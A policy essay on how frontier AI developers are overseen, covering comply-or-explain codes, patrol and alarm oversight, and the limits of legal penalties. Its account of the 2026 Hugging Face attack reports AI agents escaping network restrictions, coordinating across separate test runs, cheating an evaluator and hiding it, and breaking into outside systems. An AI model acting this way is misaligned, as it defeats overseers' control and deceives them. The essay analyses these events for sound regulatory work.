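A company that writes its own safety promises can choose ones that are easy to keep. Under a comply-or-explain rule, someone else writes a code of default conduct. A company may depart from the code, but it has to justify doing so to a particular audience that can act on the explanation.

Suppose a code says that outside experts should test whether a new model can help an amateur culture a virus, but a company about to release a model has used only its own staff. If the law required only a report, the company could describe its in-house test without mentioning that outsiders usually do this work, and only a reader who knew the field would notice the omission. Under comply-or-explain, the company must say that it did not use outside testers and explain why. Under a mandate, it could not release the model until outsiders had tested it.

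Comply-or-explain therefore adds a benchmark to disclosure but, unlike a mandate, does not require companies to meet it. A company with a bad reason for not complying can go ahead unless the audience for its explanation acts. The usual argument for accepting this is that one rule seldom suits every company. A developer might have a better virus test than the one in the code, and a mandate would make it run the worse one.

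### The UK Corporate Governance Code

Britain has used this approach for company boards for more than thirty years. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a regulator, maintains the UK Corporate Governance Code, which combines broad principles with specific provisions, such as a nine-year limit on how long a chair should serve. Companies may depart from the provisions, but the UK Listing Rules require them to disclose when they do, as Flockhart notes in *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*. The Code leaves shareholders to judge the explanations, and those who are dissatisfied can vote against the directors or sell their shares.

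Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, examined how 245 large non-financial companies used an earlier version of the Code between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the Code often gave standard explanations. A working paper with the same title, by Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), gives the detailed figures. The researchers checked eight provisions for each company in each year with data, and found 1,576 departures in 10,288 checks. Companies gave no reason for 17% of the departures, although the Code required one.

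For a typical provision, about 10% of checks found a departure. Roughly two in ten departures had no explanation, six had a general one, and two had a specific one that a reader could check. Reuters gave a general explanation in 1999, writing that it had not named a senior independent director because it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present". The engineering and aviation group BBA gave a specific one in 1998, writing that three new directors had joined within the past year and that the board needed time to settle before choosing a senior independent director. The researchers counted BBA's explanation as good because it was specific, without judging whether it made business sense, so two in ten may overstate the share of good explanations.

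The Code seemed to influence boards. Average compliance with the eight provisions rose from 76.7% to 91.4% over the period, and compliance with the one-year limit on directors' service contracts rose from 35% to 80%. There was no comparison group, so other pressures may explain part of the rise.

Shareholders apparently paid attention to compliance but hardly any to the reasons for departures. Most companies repeated the same explanation every year until they switched to full compliance, which suggests that nobody was pressing them for a better one. Share returns also suggest that investors overlooked the explanations. Companies that complied did not perform significantly better than those that departed. But a portfolio of companies that either complied or gave specific reasons returned over 12% a year more than one of companies that gave vague reasons or none, after adjustments for size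 and for the ratio of book value to market value. If investors had been acting on poor explanations, they would have sold those companies' shares and the gap would have narrowed. The size of the gap calls for some caution because the researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising.

Shareholders who intervened usually did so late. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors, and its shareholders apparently did not object while it was doing well. In July 2004, after buying its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Three more followed, and the company appointed its first non-executive director only under the resulting pressure, in March 2005. A supermarket's shareholders can recover from a bad year, but intervening this late would be little use against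 a catastrophe.

Other investors have made the opposite mistake of treating every departure as a fault. In 2012 the FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'* referred to shareholders who took a "box-ticking approach" and rejected explanations. When announcing new guidance in March, the FRC (2026) acknowledged that a culture of suspicion towards departures leads companies to declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better.

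The number of companies disclosing a departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025). The 2025 figure comes from a random sample of 100. Some of the fall probably reflects real compliance. Many companies used to depart from a provision that aligns executives' pension contributions with those of the workforce, but only three did in 2025. However, a company that expects readers to punish any departure has a reason not to disclose it, and the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) describes several companies that claimed full compliance despite undisclosed departures.

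The evidence on whether explanations have improved is mixed. In November 2024, the FRC thought their quality could still be better (FRC, 2024). A year later, it found them increasingly clear and specific (FRC, 2025). Its 2026 guidance still says that companies often give vague explanations for chairs who were not independent when appointed. One company wrote only that its directors "have determined that [the Chair] continues to lead the Board effectively". The FRC also has some stake in the answer, since it has long defended comply-or-explain against more prescriptive rules.

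The guidance sets five tests for a good explanation: it should give the background, offer a convincing rationale for the alternative, consider the risks and how to reduce them, state whether and when the company will comply, and be clear enough for a reader to judge. These tests would also work well for AI safety. The developer that skipped outside testers would have to write down what its own test might miss and when it expects to use outside testers.

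### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works in a similar way, with a regulator in place of the shareholders. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties that the code covers are binding.

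According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that signs the code may rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, then focuses on whether the company follows the code. The Office also promised to treat signatories that could not implement everything immediately as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

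A company that doesn't sign the code has to report the measures it uses instead and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office knows less about what the company does.

This is stricter than the British system in one respect, because a non-signatory has to show that its alternative meets a legal duty, while a UK company only has to give reasons for departing from a provision. A non-signatory should not be able to satisfy the Office by explaining that assessing a serious risk would have cost too much.

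Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission's April list had 28, but by September eight small organisations had disappeared from it and one had joined. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

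Meta refused to sign in July 2025. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that the company objected both to legal uncertainty and to requirements stricter than the Act itself. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. A year later, Reinisch (2026), *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, announced that Meta would sign a different EU code, but that code covers the labelling of AI-generated images and other content, not catastrophic risk.

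So far, the AI Office appears to have chosen which companies to question more by their conduct than by whether they signed the code. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reads the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to meet the requirements of its three chapters another way. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

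Signatories have still faced questions after serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more details of their models' attacks on outside systems. It asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Outsiders can't yet tell whether Meta faces more routine questioning than the signatories do, because the Commission has not published a full list of the companies it has questioned.

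### How specific the benchmark is

People can recognize a departure from a code only if the code is specific enough. One of the EU code's commitments requires a developer of the most advanced models to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An official can check whether somebody holds each of them. Even so, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a whole report, including a detailed checklist, on what this commitment means.

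Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no one requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

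Her criticism identifies a way around comply-or-explain. If the code asks only for an "appropriate" virus test, a developer can use an easy test and report that it complied, without explaining anything. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarizes raises the related problem that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

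California's SB 53 imposes a duty that resembles comply-or-explain but sets no default standard. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The developer can choose which standards to discuss and doesn't have to list the parts it leaves out. It could truthfully write that it draws on a well-known standard where appropriate, and a reader would learn very little about how its practices differ from that standard.

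A developer could supply the missing benchmark itself by promising, in its California framework, to follow the safety chapter of the EU code. The state could then penalize it for breaking that promise. But a developer gains little from risking a second penalty for the same conduct. A short amendment that named a standard and required developers to justify each departure from it would be more reliable.

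### Who could reject an explanation

UK shareholders mostly ignored companies' explanations, even though they stood to lose money if a weak board ruined the company. The people whom an engineered pathogen would kill have far more at stake, but they have no vote in the AI developer and most have never dealt with it. The developer's shareholders are a poor substitute because they profit from releases and would bear only a small part of the harm.

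The AI Office comes closest to representing the public, because it can question a weak explanation and act on the answer. Others can alert it to problems, but the general public's complaint tool covers only AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Reports about the underlying models have to come from people who work with the developer or from firms that build on its models. The main weakness is that a developer can release a model without waiting for the Office's verdict.

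For an official to reject an explanation in time, the law would need to add four things:

- a default precise enough that both sides can agree whether the company departed from it;
- a named office that has to answer each explanation in writing, with reasons;
- a deadline for the answer that falls before the release;
- a duty on the company to follow the default if the office rejects its explanation.

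The second has a precedent in a revision of the UK Code, which encouraged institutional shareholders to write to a company when they did not accept its position. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues expected this to produce better explanations. The fourth would give the office power over the company's decision as well as its explanation, two powers that Lindberg's definition of accountability is meant to separate. It would still be more flexible than an ordinary mandate, because a developer with a better virus test could persuade the office to accept it, and the office could then add it to the code for everyone.

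Officials would take the blame if an exception they had allowed led to a disaster, so they might become as suspicious of departures as some British investors are. Developers would then follow the default even where they knew of something safer. One safeguard is to keep flexibility only where companies use it well. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared how often companies departing from each provision gave a specific reason and how often they gave none. Specific reasons were more common than silence for the provision on the senior independent director, but less common for the rule that non-executives should fill at least a third of the board. Since 98% of companies already followed that rule, the researchers thought little would be lost by making it compulsory.

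A legislature could run the same comparison on an AI code after two or three years. If developers that skip outside tests for biological dangers never give a good reason, the legislature could make those tests mandatory and still let developers depart from the rest of the code if they explain why.

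## How overseers find out: routine inspection and outside complaints

An office that judges a company's explanations also has to find out what the company left out. It can inspect the company or wait for someone to complain. Political scientists have studied this choice mainly in the US Congress, which oversees agencies that know far more about their own work than legislators do. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a pessimistic school of thought whose members assume that experts will use their knowledge to mislead legislators, and conclude that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up.

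### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) were less pessimistic in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, which calls the two methods of finding out "police patrols" and "fire alarms". On a patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's conduct without waiting for a complaint. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings as examples. Under a fire-alarm system, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch an agency themselves, such as access to its information and a right to challenge its decisions.

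McCubbins and Schwartz disagreed with scholars who had seen few patrols and concluded that Congress was neglecting oversight. They thought legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms. On patrol, legislators spend much of their time examining conduct that nobody minds, and voters give them little credit for that work. Patrols also cover only a sample of conduct, so they can miss a violation that has seriously hurt someone, but the person hurt is likely to complain. Many laws state their goals so vaguely that legislators can't recognize a violation until a complaint gives them a concrete case. And the people who complain do much of the work of monitoring. According to Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, the prospect of a complaint may even make an agency comply before anyone complains.

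But alarms work only if someone outside the agency notices the harm and can report it, and Congress hears about it while it can still do something useful. If an agency wrongly refuses a thousand pension claims, the claimants know about it and want the money, and the agency can still pay them a year later. Individual legislators also have to decide to step in. Hall and Miler (2008) note that researchers knew far less about those decisions than about the procedures that let people complain.

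The people who raise alarms have interests of their own. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, expects the groups that gain or lose from a regulation to hold more extreme views than either Congress or the agency. She argues that Congress might still believe a group if the group gave something up to report, if it would be punished for lying, or if Congress knows that the group shares its goals.

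Cameron and Gordon describe another bias, from a model by the economist Canice Prendergast. Clients complain when an agency wrongly denies them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one, just as students complain only about unexpectedly low grades. This bias is dangerous with AI models, because a developer that relied on users' complaints would tend to loosen its filters. A biology teacher will complain if the filters block a harmless question, but someone who gets real help with a pathogen will keep quiet.

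### Later evidence from Congress

Several later studies found more patrolling than the 1984 article suggests. Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* cites data that Joel Aberbach published in 1990, in which patrols were more common than responses to alarms, at least in the domestic policy areas he examined. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) also say that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring, though often in response to dissatisfied groups. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) still repeats the older view that Congress favours alarms and avoids patrols.

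Findings about oversight depend partly on what researchers count as oversight. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, argue that scholars had largely overlooked what oversight is. Using new data, they find that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than earlier researchers had thought.

These studies mostly measure how often Congress uses each method rather than how much harm each one prevents. According to *Efficacy of congressional oversight*, decades of research haven't settled even the broader question of how well legislatures control agencies.

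There is some evidence that an overseer with little capacity of its own can't rely on others to report. US police forces are responsible for collecting data on the people they kill, yet many killings go unreported. Cook and Fortunato attribute this partly to local assemblies that lack the means to oversee the police, and argue that well-resourced state legislatures may get more disclosure. A state office that receives AI incident reports could have a similar problem if it can't tell when one is missing.

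### Which AI arrangements are patrols and which are alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz's distinction also applies to current and forthcoming arrangements for overseeing frontier AI, though one or two don't fit it neatly.

| Arrangement | Method | Who starts it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by US and UK government institutes | Patrol | The institute, usually with the developer's cooperation | It may see a model only shortly before release |
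| Outside evaluators embedded in a company | Patrol | The developer, by its own promise | The developer can withdraw their access |
| Illinois's yearly audit, from 2028 | Patrol | The developer, because the law requires it | It checks compliance, not whether the model is safe |
| Incident reports to a state | Alarm | The developer | The developer reports on itself, and only above a threshold |
| Whistleblowing | Alarm | An employee | California's Act protects a narrow group |
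| Third-party researchers | A private patrol that can raise an alarm | The researchers | They usually can't see internal systems |
| Complaints from victims | Alarm | The victim | There has to be a victim who knows what happened |

In congressional oversight, the people an agency has harmed usually raise the alarm, but the state AI laws require developers to report their own incidents. The developer knows the most about what happened, but it also has the strongest reason to decide that the incident wasn't serious enough to report.

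Embedded evaluators could be the most thorough patrol in the table. In September 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. An evaluator with that access could look at a training run in progress, whereas a government tester might first see the model months later.

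Both pledges are voluntary, and their value depends on who the evaluators are, when they started, which internal systems they can open and whether they can go to a regulator without the company's permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that evaluators should be neither paid by the company nor answerable to it, even when they work inside its building. Access and independence would not in themselves give evaluators the power to halt anything.

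### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested several of these arrangements. Between May and July, OpenAI was running AI agents in internal training and cybersecurity evaluations, under restrictions meant to keep them off the open internet. According to a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, whose account Rosenbacke and colleagues summarize, the agents got around the network restrictions, communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

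The engineers who noticed unauthorised traffic in May had the first chance to raise an alarm, but they didn't understand its wider significance until the audit in July. OpenAI responded to some of what it saw by rebuilding a service the agents had been using and wiping their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

Hugging Face's investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They believe the agents were looking for the answers to their test instead of solving it. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets with apparent links to such tests.

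The public learned of all this in stages:

- On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part.
- On 26 August OpenAI published a fuller account, which said that several models had taken part, mainly an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.
- In September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, as Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports. He sued on 16 November.

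The first public alarm came from the victim, Hugging Face, about two months after OpenAI's engineers had seen the first signs. It was unusually convincing. Admitting a break-in is embarrassing for a company that stores other people's data, so outsiders had reason to believe Hugging Face on Bawn's first ground. The company also had detailed records. Cameron and Gordon stress that an alarm loses much of its force if the audience can't easily verify it, because the accused can dismiss it as fake. An employee who says that a virus test was too easy would have a much harder time convincing anyone.

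However, victims can report only the incidents that affect them. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time of the lawsuit. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the larger figure is also more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK cautions that it doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Some of the incidents may have had no outside victim, since the complaint mentions OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation.

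The larger number came out because one alarm led to an investigation, which then worked like a patrol. The investigation had limits too. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling it and of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a further allegation that the company missed or ignored earlier signs of agents escaping while assuring the public that it constantly oversaw its tests. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. NPR reports that OpenAI had already admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

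### Why California's law did not require a report

California's SB 53 had been in force for half a year when the attack happened, and one of its main provisions is a duty to report serious incidents. But the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The likely reason is the Act's definition of a "critical safety incident". Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, lists three kinds:

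- unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to harm such as death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt, so the third kind doesn't apply. The second kind requires catastrophic harm. When the law passed, Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* described autonomous cyberattacks as reportable. But the Act mentions cyberattacks in its definition of catastrophic risk, and an attack that exposed five datasets falls far below that definition's thresholds for casualties and damage.

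It is less clear whether the Act covers the deceptive behaviour Jacobs also mentions. The Act covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no one is hurt. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. In tests meant to measure hacking, OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The exclusion arguably shouldn't apply, because those tests weren't designed to provoke deception, but a developer deciding whether to report itself could easily read the clause the other way.

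Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead. The legislature could also close this gap with a smaller change, by requiring developers to report any loss of control in which a model reaches a system outside the company, whether or not anyone is hurt.

A low threshold is workable for frontier AI because there are only a few developers, and 80 reports from one of them is manageable. The usual objection is that a low threshold produces too many reports, which is a real risk for an office that receives thousands. Cameron and Gordon describe a similar problem in research on judges whose dissents alert a higher court to bad decisions. If the judges dissent too often over marginal cases, the higher court stops paying attention. Singer and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify*, list how to triage incident information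 among the choices California needs to make early.

The definition also affects whistleblowers, because the Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin points out that this leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and most other staff. An infrastructure engineer who saw strange traffic in May might have had no protection under the Act if she had reported it to the state. An embedded evaluator who works for an outside organisation would probably have none either, although the evaluator's job is to notice such problems.

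### Harm that happens only once

Outside complaints work well for detecting small harms that recur often. Suppose a faulty product injures 100 people a year, and each of them has a 5% chance of complaining to the regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody complains is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The regulator will almost certainly hear about the problem within a year, and can order a fix before another 100 people are injured.

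With an engineered pathogen, the first harm an outsider can see may be the outbreak itself. The conditions for a useful alarm would not be met, because nobody is hurt before the outbreak, the person misusing the model won't report it, and by the time doctors notice, it is too late to withhold the model's help. Break-ins by AI agents are closer to the faulty product, because they have been frequent, have left records and have so far been recoverable. That is probably why alarms have worked tolerably well for break-ins, but it doesn't show that they would work for biological weapons.

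Random inspections are also likely to miss rare events. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts found four cases of models breaking into real systems. If each case appeared in one transcript, an inspector who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 3% chance of seeing any of them.

Routine inspection can check conditions that exist all the time, such as whether a test environment is really sealed off or whether anyone reads the alerts. If a model's filters fail in one of every 20 attempts to get help with a virus, a tester who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of getting through at least once, and she can do this before the release, when nobody has been harmed. Unlike outside complaints, this kind of inspection can give a warning before a first, irreversible catastrophe.

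### What patrols cost

The first drawback of routine inspection is that inspectors need access to the logs of a developer's internal runs, which also contain its most valuable secrets. The attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's own tests, so a government institute that examined finished models shortly before release would probably have missed the problem. An inspector would have needed to see those logs to catch it in May.

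Expertise is probably scarcer. OpenAI's engineers misread the traffic even though they had designed the tests. An outside inspector would know less about normal traffic but might be less inclined to explain the anomaly away.

Congress's oversight of the intelligence agencies shows how badly routine inspection can go when the work is both secret and technical. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains that other committees get help from watchdog groups, journalists and concerned citizens, but the intelligence committees do most of their work in classified form. They have to rely on inspection because few outsiders can report problems. The Congressional Research Service's *A Perspective on Congress’s Oversight Function* lists secrecy, complexity and a lack of outside help as constraints on them. The Hoover Institution's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* largely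 blames Congress itself, which has limited expertise and weak power over the agencies' budgets. Electoral incentives have led members to block reforms even when they knew about the problems.

Frontier AI is less closed to outsiders than intelligence work, because anyone can buy access to a released model and test it. But developers' internal runs are about as closed as intelligence work, and legislators have just as little incentive to spend time on them. A permanent agency with its own technical staff would be better placed to carry out routine inspections than a committee whose members need results before the next election.

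Outside reports can make routine inspections much easier by showing inspectors what to look for. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure. Meta has since also reported break-ins by its own systems, according to NPR. A regulator could require every developer to search its records whenever one of them reports a new kind of failure.

Even when an inspection finds a problem immediately, someone still has to act on it. California's complaint describes an OpenAI training run on 20 September in which an agent escaped its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had tightened its security by then and allegedly detected the escape within minutes. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

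## Legal penalties and their limits against catastrophe

An overseer who learns of a breach too late to stop it can still penalize the company, and the prospect of a penalty may prevent the next breach.

### When a penalty deters

In the simplest economic model, a penalty deters a company from a breach when p × F > G, where F is the size of the penalty, p is the chance that the authorities catch the company and make it pay, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

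Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation of SB 53 equals about 26 minutes of that revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover is $600 million, or 11 days. If the developer's framework requires a safeguard that would delay a new model by two weeks, and the model would add 5% to revenue, skipping the safeguard would bring in about $38 million. The developer would profit even if California were certain to impose its maximum for one violation. If skipping the safeguard also broke the EU's duty to mitigate risk, a 7% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter it. The $38 million overstates the gain because serving customers costs money, but even a tenth of it is nearly four times California's maximum.

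California's penalty is a better deterrent when a company has less to gain by breaking the law. If an honest report on a new model costs $200,000 in staff time, writing it is cheaper than risking a $1 million penalty whenever the chance of being penalized is above 20%. A missing report is also easy to notice. The penalty is therefore much better suited to preventing failures to publish than to influencing decisions about when to launch.

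At the rate Anthropic was earning in the first half of 2026, California's maximum fine of $1 million is 16 minutes of revenue. The company took in $16.3 billion in those six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The EU's cap depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. Anthropic was earning that much every day and a half.

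Other areas of law already cost developers more than SB 53 does. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, mentions a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. The settlement is 1,500 times the maximum penalty under SB 53.

### Harm larger than the company

Under liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes, so it owes more when the harm is greater. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) asked when liability controls risk better than rules that apply before any accident. His answer depends on whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, who knows more about the risk, and what each system costs to run.

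The plainest problem with using legal penalties to deter catastrophic risk is that a developer may be unable to pay them. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an average of $1 billion. The developer is worth $1 trillion, roughly the value that CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says Anthropic is expected to exceed. It can lose at most that $1 trillion, so its own average loss is only $100 million. If better filters would remove the risk but cost $300 million in delay, the developer is better off releasing the model without them, although everyone else is much worse off. Raising the damages would not help, because the company could not pay them.

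Those who cause harm can also avoid being sued. After an engineered pandemic, victims would have to show that the attacker had used a particular model and that its help made a difference. If the attacker ran a copy of published weights on his own computer, the developer would have no logs of what he asked. SB 53 gives victims no right to sue over breaches of its safety duties (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), so they would have to rely on other law. If the catastrophe were bad enough, there might be no working court to hear them. An executive who expected to die in such a disaster would already want to prevent it to stay alive, and the prospect of a lawsuit would not strengthen that motive.

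Sometimes there is nobody to sue. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) used 20 questions to check OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, for conditions that make accountability unachievable, and found 17 of those conditions. In one incident, an agent attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Nobody could identify the agent's operator, and the agent itself could not be sued or imprisoned. Frontier developers are easy to identify today, so this problem mostly concerns models that have spread beyond their developers' control.

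Differences in knowledge usually favor liability over regulation. A regulator that misjudges the risk will write poor rules, as Shavell notes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, whereas liability lets the company choose its own precautions. Developers know their models better than officials do. But liability makes a company careful only about dangers it recognizes, and OpenAI's engineers did not recognize the importance of the strange traffic they saw in May. Governments may also know more than developers do about weapons and the people trying to build them.

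Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator needs staff every year. But there are only a few frontier developers to oversee, so the saving is small compared with the possible harm.

In his companion model, Shavell generally favours using liability and regulation together, rather than replacing liability with regulation. But in the 1983 working paper that preceded his article, he wrote that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment ought to be "directly constrained in important ways". An engineered pathogen fits that description better than most hazards governments already regulate, because the harm could exceed any company's assets and the injurer might well avoid being sued.

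### Insurance and personal liability

Compulsory insurance could ease the first problem. An insurer with its own money at stake might inspect a developer's tests and charge more if they were weak, so the developer would pay for risky conduct before anyone was hurt.

The insurance market can't yet cover the worst cases. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers are already writing broad exclusions for AI into ordinary policies. They did the same with cyberattacks before selling dedicated cover, so a larger market for AI cover may follow.

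Every insurance policy has a limit. If the limit were $10 billion, the insurer would lose the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one, so it would base its premiums and inspections mainly on smaller, more likely losses. That might make developers much more careful about break-ins but do little to prevent pandemics.

Another weakness of company fines is that the people who decide on a release don't pay them. Personal liability addresses this. In a separate suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office asks a court to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm to people in Florida, which it blames on his "reckless and willful conduct". No executive could pay for a catastrophe either, but a prison sentence is a serious penalty for anyone, however rich their employer.

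Insurance can weaken this threat too, since companies commonly buy policies that cover their directors' legal costs. Personal liability may also discourage executives from learning about dangers. If a chief executive is liable only for dangers she knew about, she has a reason not to commission a rigorous test of whether a model can help someone culture a virus. A law could avoid this by requiring her to certify that the company ran specified tests and reported the results truthfully. Prosecutors could then bring a case over a false certificate before anyone is harmed.

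### Penalizing earlier breaches

The same approach answers much of Shavell's objection to liability. A state can penalize a skipped test, a false report or a badly sealed test environment years before a disaster, while the company can still pay and the courts still work. Repeated violations are also easier to catch. If officials have a 30% chance of detecting each skipped test, a company that skips a promised test before each of five releases has an 83% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83), possibly before the release that would have done the damage.

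Penalizing small breaches can help prevent a catastrophe only if the two share causes. A company that loses control of its agents in tests probably has weak monitoring, which could also allow a far worse incident. The link is weaker for breaches of reporting rules, since a developer can report honestly and on time about tests that are too easy.

Someone also has to decide in advance which precautions to require, so the regulator's lack of knowledge becomes a problem again. Such penalties are more a way to enforce regulation than an alternative to it.

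Penalties should also reflect the risk a company created, even if nothing went wrong. In the example above, the release imposed an average harm of $1 billion. To make the developer bear that cost, the penalty would have to be $1 billion if officials caught every such breach, and $2 billion if they caught half. The EU's maximum penalty reaches $1 billion only for companies with turnover above about $33 billion. A judge may also find it hard to justify an enormous penalty for a release that hurt nobody.

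### The Midas Project's complaint

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by late November 2026. The best-known allegation came in February, a month after the Act took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The group claimed that this rating committed OpenAI to safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

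OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model with high cyber risk could also work independently for long periods, and it said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relying on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

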